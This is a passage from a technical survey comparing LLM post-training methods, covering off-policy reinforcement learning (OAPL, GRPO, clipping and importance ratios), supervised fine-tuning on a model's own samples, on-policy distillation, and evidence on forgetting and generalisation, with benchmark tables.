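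In the first experiment, OAPL trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on competition mathematics, refreshing the copy of the model that generated samples every 50 updates. The baseline was GRPO with importance ratios and samples at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems and learned more steadily, and it remained stable when the copy was refreshed only every 100 updates. Both methods also raised pass@k above the starting model's for every k up to 256, unlike in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

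The test on code went much further. Ritter and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the base of DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a modified GRPO. They

1. generated eight programs for every problem in DeepCoder's training set
2. dropped the problems without a correct program
3. trained on the rest for one pass, about 400 updates, without refreshing the samples
4. generated new programs for 4,000 problems with the resulting model and trained on them for four passes.

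On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the model trained with OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder's pass@k at every k. OAPL used about 200,000 generated programs in training, and DeepCoder used about 650,000. DeepCoder's early programs had a shorter length limit, but its total is still 580,000 if each of those counts as half a program.

It is less certain that OAPL matched DeepCoder than that it trained more efficiently. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, and the model scored lower in their evaluation. They also selected the best of four OAPL checkpoints on the same benchmark they used to report its score. The two training recipes differ in more than the loss, since OAPL's dropped unsolved problems and reused its second set of programs four times. The experiment shows that training can tolerate a lag of 400 updates, but without a GRPO run on the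 same stored programs, it can't show how much of that tolerance comes from the regression loss.

Other methods use the same property of the best policy. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use it to derive one objective for both on-policy and off-policy data, and they report gains on MATH. Ritter and colleagues note that Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025, was also trained with a squared loss, with the group's mean reward in place of V.

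### REINFORCE without the on-policy assumption

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* arrives at GRPO's basic update from a similar starting point. It adds a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. Since all outputs have the same penalised reward at the best policy, one can train by minimising the squared differences between the penalised rewards of pairs of samples. Before the first step, the model has not moved and the penalties are zero, so only the plain rewards are left. Adding up the gradients of all pairs then gives

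Σ (R(x, y) − R̄) ∇log π(y | x), multiplied by a constant

where R̄ is the group's mean reward. This is REINFORCE with a group baseline, and nothing in the derivation requires the samples to come from the current model.

However, the derivation justifies each update but doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. In one example, three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampling policy chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Training settles on the second action, although the third is better, because the second appears much more often in the samples. Arnal and colleagues found the same effect with fixed samples. The paper therefore recommends limiting how far each update can go or choosing the samples more carefully.

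### What keeps training stable

In GRPO, the importance ratio multiplies each token's gradient and determines when clipping blocks an update. Two of the studies removed these functions one at a time.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* trained Qwen2.5-3B on the number puzzle Countdown, with two updates per batch. *Group-Relative REINFORCE* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In one setting, it refreshed the sampling model every 16 updates, with an additional delay of eight. In both studies, training without multiplying by the importance ratio made almost no difference as long as clipping was kept, while training without clipping became unstable or collapsed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE* also widened the permitted range of ratios from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3, which made training faster and kept it stable, except when all samples came from the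 initial model.

Bai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the multiplication. They replaced clipping with a KL penalty, which lowers each token's advantage by β times the sum of the log-ratios between the current model and a recent reference, from that token to the end of the output. They proved that with single-token importance ratios, the only fixed point of this update is the optimal policy under the KL penalty, even if the samples come from a mixture of older model versions. The proof assumes exact expectations, unmodified rewards and samples that cover all outputs. Their practical version caps each log-ratio at 0.05 and normalises the rewards, so the proof does not fully apply to it.

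Trained on samples up to 16 updates old, Qwen3-1.7B did best with a separate ratio for each token. When Bai and colleagues removed the ratios, or used the answer's average ratio for every token, accuracy on new problems fell substantially during training.

| Study | Lag | Ratio as a multiplier | Limit on movement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary* | Two updates per batch | Removed | Clipping | Stable |
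| *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary* | Two updates per batch | Kept | None | Unstable |
| *Group-Relative REINFORCE* | Refresh every 16 updates, plus a delay of 8 | Removed | Clipping | About the same as GRPO |
| Bai and colleagues | Up to 16 updates | Removed | KL cost | Accuracy fell |
| Bai and colleagues | Refresh every 64 updates | Kept | None | Collapse at 8 and 32 billion parameters |
| Ritter and colleagues | 50 to about 400 updates | Removed | Squared loss | Stable |

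The studies agree that training usually needs some limit on how far the policy moves, but they disagree on whether it also needs the ratio as a multiplier. This may be because clipping blocks many of the tokens whose ratios are far from 1. Multiplying by the ratio changes little for most of the other tokens, so leaving it out does little harm. Without clipping, the ratios can move further from 1 and the correction matters more. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

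Dropping the ratio also saves time, because the training software no longer has to recompute the older version's probabilities. For a model with 32 billion parameters, recomputing them for 128 outputs of 32,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary* therefore replaces clipping with a rule that needs only the current model and skips every answer whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86. One pass through the training problems took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, or 15% less time. The saving would be smaller compared with a system that reuses the probabilities from generation. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was slightly higher than with GRPO: 26.0% versus 25.5% for one model and 34.0% versus 33.0% for another.

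Training skips confident answers because a small change in a probability alters the distribution most when that probability is near 0 or 1. Changing a probability p by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). A change of 0.01 gives 0.0002 at p = 0.5 and 0.0026 at p = 0.98, about 13 times as much. Skipping the same number of answers at random led to a collapse within 100 steps, so the choice of answers mattered.

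Training on fresh samples could also be unstable. In the same study, GRPO collapsed even when each batch was used for only one update. The ratio is then always 1, so clipping never takes effect. A weak KL penalty only delayed the collapse. GRPO does not always collapse under these conditions, though. Bai and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on fresh samples, with one update per batch and no clipping, and it did about as well as their own method.

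The KL cost outperformed GRPO on older samples. When staleness rose from 4 to 16 updates, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1% with GRPO but rose from 48.1% to 48.4% with the KL cost. With a refresh every 64 updates, Qwen3-8B reached 50% accuracy on its training problems after about 200 updates with the KL cost, compared with 640 with GRPO. Clipping kept GRPO stable but slowed its learning.

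### Rules in developers' own systems

Large developers mostly keep the lag small and use rules to discard or cap samples. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's training left out answers with a negative advantage if the current model had moved too far from the version that generated them. This resembles TOPR's treatment of wrong answers, but uses a cut-off instead of a gradually shrinking weight. The developers of Kimi-Researcher, an agent from 2025, also discarded some negative samples because these made the model's outputs more likely to lose variety.

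A training method that works at one lag may fail at another. MiniMax introduced CISPO, which caps each token's importance-sampling ratio, with its M1 model in 2025. When Bai and colleagues used CISPO but refreshed the model that generated samples only every 64 updates, Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters first improved and then lost much of their accuracy.

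## The model's own samples with a supervised loss

Moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning usually changes both the source of the samples and the loss. Training a model on its own outputs with the ordinary supervised loss changes only the source, which makes it a good test of how much the source matters.

### Supervised training as a policy gradient

If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and incorrect answers 0, REINFORCE without a baseline divides the summed gradients of the correct answers by the number of samples, N. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers divides the same sum by the number of correct answers, K, so its update points in the same direction and is N/K times as large. For example, if a quarter of the answers are correct, dividing the fine-tuning learning rate by four makes the two updates identical. This holds only for the first update, because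 the stored answers are off-policy after that.

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved this identity and tried the method on planning puzzles. Qwen3-4B attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three domains, and a program kept the valid plans. They fine-tuned the model on these plans and repeated the process for five generations, carrying over valid plans from earlier generations. The number of solved tasks rose by 196% in two domains and by 401% in the third. They trained and tested on the same tasks, so memorised solutions may explain part of the gain. But a model had to find each plan before later generations could memorise it, and later generations found much longer plans. In a block-stacking domain, the original model's plans rarely exceeded 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many longer plans, with up to 35 steps.

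Corrêa and colleagues kept only the shortest plan for each task, so every solved task counted equally, as in MaxRL. Choosing the shortest plan also implicitly rewards brevity. They point out that selection can create such implicit rewards unintentionally. If people publish the outputs they like and a company trains its next model on text from the web, those choices act as a reward, which may conflict with the model's safety training.

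A second identity covers demonstrations written by somebody else. For a demonstration w,

∇log π(w | x) = E[(1[y = w] / π(y | x)) ∇log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π

where 1[y = w] is 1 if the sample matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. In the three-output example, the model draws the reference one time in five, and each draw counts five times, so the average is exactly the likelihood gradient, (0.8, −0.3, −0.5).

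The weight 1/π matters most for rare demonstrations. If the model would write a demonstration once in a million attempts, a policy gradient with an exact-match reward would almost never see it. The weight of a million cancels that rarity. Supervised training can therefore teach outputs that the model would never find, but it also pushes the model hardest where the demonstration differs most from what the model would write. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to a reference token's logit is 1 minus the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, therefore overstate the problem for ordinary fine-tuning when they blame this weight for "gradient explosion".

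Reducing the weight seems to help. DFT, one of the methods in their comparison, multiplies each token's gradient by its probability, much as GOLD does. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, DFT scored 64.4% on the MATH benchmark, against 60.7% for plain supervised training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 70.4% against 67.2%, but with DeepSeekMath-7B it gained only half a point. GFT reduces the weight only for unlikely tokens and also adds a teacher's solutions, the model's own samples and group advantages. It scored 70.5% and 77.3% with the two Qwen models, but 44.8% with DeepSeekMath, below the 46.5% of plain supervised training.

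### Shortening a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often write far longer answers than necessary. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* starts from GRPO and removes the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the baseline. The reward is 1 for a correct answer of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 for anything else. With these changes, the method reduces to supervised training on the model's own short, correct answers, filtered from eight fresh samples per question.

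The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. ThinkPrune is a reinforcement learning method with the same kind of reward. CRST fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of its own concise answers.

| Training | 1.5B, accuracy | 1.5B, tokens | 7B, accuracy | 7B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| CRST | 55.6% | 7,892 | 71.6% | 8,089 |
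| ThinkPrune | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| Fresh samples, supervised loss | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

The supervised method shortened the model's solutions by 70% to 80% with almost no loss of accuracy. The share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts also stayed about the same, although the method discards every wrong answer. The model could already reason well, so training only had to make some of its existing solutions more likely than others. On the smaller model, each step took about half the time and memory of a ThinkPrune step, and the whole run took about 30% as long.

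CRST and the fresh-sample method differ in more than the age of their data, so the paper also reports a closer comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model. One arm drew fresh samples for every update. The other used seven datasets in turn, each generated and filtered in the same way and covering as many questions as 50 updates of the first arm, and trained on each once before generating the next. With fresh samples, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy held, whereas with the fixed datasets, answers became only modestly shorter and accuracy dropped substantially. In the main experiment, training on fresh samples shortened the same model's answers on MATH-500 from 4,132 tokens to 1,178, while its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.4%.

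This lag is surprisingly short for the damage it did, since OAPL trained stably on samples up to about 400 updates old. In principle, stored samples should have been enough, because a model that perfectly imitated its short, correct answers would write nothing else, and filtering its answers again would change nothing. The difference probably comes from imperfect learning. Fresh samples reveal errors that training has just introduced. If the model starts writing answers that are too short to be correct, the filter removes them from the next batch, whereas a stored dataset keeps pushing the model toward short answers. The paper did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers one model and one benchmark.

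Changing the sampling temperature gave further evidence. At 0.3 and 0.6, the samples came from a narrower distribution than the model's own, and training on them shortened the answers too much. Accuracy fell or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising. These results fit Marek and Ryabinin's argument about training on samples from a faulty copy of the model.

### A teacher that scores every token

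On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback than filtering, which judges each answer only as a whole. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. The loss is the divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions at each point. If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence from teacher to student is 0.37. If the distributions match, it is zero. This addresses exposure bias because the student gets corrections on its own prefixes, including those that contain mistakes.

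In on-policy distillation, the student still has to generate text, but the teacher can score it in a single pass. One answer provides a signal at every token, whereas GRPO needs a group with both right and wrong answers to get a signal. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which on-policy distillation needed fewer samples and less computation than reinforcement learning.

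*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) compared the approaches on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It used GSM8K as the target task and two other benchmarks to measure what the model forgot.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised, mild | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Supervised, aggressive | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Distilled from the mild model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
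| Distilled from the aggressive model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The damaged teacher's student beat its teacher on all three tests. On the two tests of older abilities, it scored between the teacher and the original model, so it may have picked up only some of the damage. The healthy teacher's student did no better than its teacher.

These students did not learn from token-by-token scores. When Nie matched only the next-token distributions, GSM8K accuracy fell to 4.0%. In the version that worked, the student imitated short continuations that the teacher wrote from the student's prefixes. This takes more compute because the teacher also has to generate text.

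### Does training on own samples reduce forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised training, running each with dozens of settings to find its best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on the benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered them, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

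The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. The R² was 0.96 for the small network that labelled digits, which is the figure Lambert quotes, and 0.71 for the language models. In the digit network, measures of how far the weights had moved were much worse predictors, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58.

Their explanation is that filtering a model's own samples changes the model as little as possible. Of all distributions that produce only correct answers, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. In the three-output example, filtering turns (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.6, 0), a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. A model that always writes the reference has a divergence of log 5, or 1.61.

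If this is right, supervised training on suitable labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning does. For the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the fully correct labelling closest to the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

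*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting, and found that plain REINFORCE resisted forgetting as well as GRPO did. But fine-tuning only on samples from the initial model caused severe forgetting, even though the theory implies that correct samples from that model should be the safest data. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting. As in the experiment on shortening reasoning, it seems to matter that the samples come from the current model and not just a similar one.

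Two papers from 2026 dispute the general claim from opposite sides. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that a model can also learn from plain supervised training on outside demonstrations without much forgetting, if developers choose the training settings with both goals in mind. In Nie's table, for example, the mild supervised run gained more on GSM8K than reinforcement learning did, without forgetting more. But careless tuning cannot be the whole explanation, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings.

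Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that standard reinforcement learning causes severe forgetting when a model that handles images and text learns a varied series of reasoning tasks. They point out that the usual KL penalty measures change on the current task, while the forgetting occurs on earlier ones. They instead penalised changes in behaviour on the earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting at all three model sizes. The 2025 experiments used a single new task, which may be too easy a test of forgetting.

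### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a street navigation task, then tested them with changed rules or visual appearance. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled the changes, while supervised models kept applying the rules they had learned. Reinforcement learning started from a supervised model because the output format was too unstable otherwise.

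Hou and colleagues reproduced the gap in a different setting, training Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and testing it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. GRPO had used eight answers per problem, whereas the usual supervised dataset has one. To look for the cause of the gap, they therefore varied both the number of answers per problem and the model that wrote them.

| Training | Source of the answers | Number of answers | Average outside mathematics |
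|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8 |
| GRPO | The model itself | 8 per problem | 43.8 |
| Supervised | Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| Supervised | The GRPO-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| Supervised | 70% GRPO-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| Supervised | Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| Supervised | The GRPO-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| Supervised | 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

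With enough answers from a closely related model, supervised training matched GRPO. The 0.6-point lead in the last row is within the margin of error. The larger dataset from Qwen3-14B still left the model 7 points behind, so the number of answers alone was not enough. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture again matched GRPO, with 42.6 against 42.5.

Reinforcement learning is still needed, because the best answers came from a model already trained with GRPO. About 71% of the answers in the large datasets were wrong, but adding them still improved the results. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain sound intermediate steps.

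Answer format may also explain much of the original gap. Nearly three quarters of the difference between GRPO and supervised training on Qwen3-14B's answers comes from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. The supervised model scored about 1% on both. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, and a score of 1% suggests that the model mostly failed to answer in a form the grader could read. On the other ten tests, the supervised model did generalise, though somewhat less than the GRPO model. The untrained model averaged 37.5, the supervised model 41.7 and the GRPO model 44.7.

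Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of training on more answers to rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in the training answers and identified 138, many of which appeared only occasionally. A model trained without the rare methods used them in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model trained with them.

The choice of problems matters too. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of the gap in generalization to reinforcement learning filtering its data, since only problems of medium difficulty provide a signal. The paper proposes filtering supervised data as well. Hou and colleagues' results fit this account. When they dropped the problems that GRPO never solved, about 10,000 answers remained, and the model trained on those did better outside mathematics than the one trained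 on the full set.

### Rewriting demonstrations to resemble the model's text

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, bring demonstrations closer to the model without any reinforcement learning. Their target is the distribution that filtering would produce, meaning the model's own outputs restricted to those equivalent to the expert's solution. For hard problems the model would almost never write such an output, so they start from the expert's solution and revise it step by step:

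1. cut the current draft at a random point
2. let the model write a new ending with the expert's solution in its prompt
3. keep the new draft with a probability that depends on how likely the model would be to write it without that help, compared with the old draft.

This takes a lot of computation, though only once. By the paper's formula, a single text of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating well over 100,000 tokens. The comparison includes self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with the expert's solution in its prompt. In the table, "new" is accuracy on the trained task and "old" is the average on benchmarks of earlier abilities.

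| Training | Chemistry, new | Chemistry, old | Mathematics, new | Mathematics, old | Medicine, new | Medicine, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 60.3% | 31.5% | 42.2% | 35.3% | 60.3% |
| Supervised, expert text | 61.8% | 52.0% | 24.3% | 38.9% | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| Supervised, simple rewrite | 61.3% | 55.8% | – | – | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 40.4% | 46.6% | 50.1% |
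| GRPO | – | – | 45.7% | 41.4% | – | – |
| Supervised, revised text | 66.0% | 58.6% | 49.5% | 42.0% | 45.8% | 51.6% |

(The paper prints 59.7% for the untrained model in chemistry and medicine, but its five scores average 60.3%.)

In mathematics, training on the expert's own text made the model worse, while training on the revised text raised its score above GRPO's. Both runs used the same loss, so the 25-point difference comes entirely from the data. Reinforcement learning after this training on the revised text raised the score further, to 54.5%.

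Training on revised text that resembled the model's own output did not prevent forgetting in medicine, where scores on old abilities fell by almost 9 points. The resource-intensive revision also added almost nothing there over a simple rewrite in the model's own words, but in chemistry it added nearly 5 points on the new task.

The method can also enable a model to solve new problems. After training on revised chemistry demonstrations, OLMo-3-7B still outperformed the untrained model even with many attempts per question. On one question that the untrained model had never solved, it succeeded in 67.2% of attempts. However, the revised demonstrations have to suit the model being trained. Training Qwen on demonstrations revised for OLMo worked much worse than all the other methods that Karan and colleagues compared.
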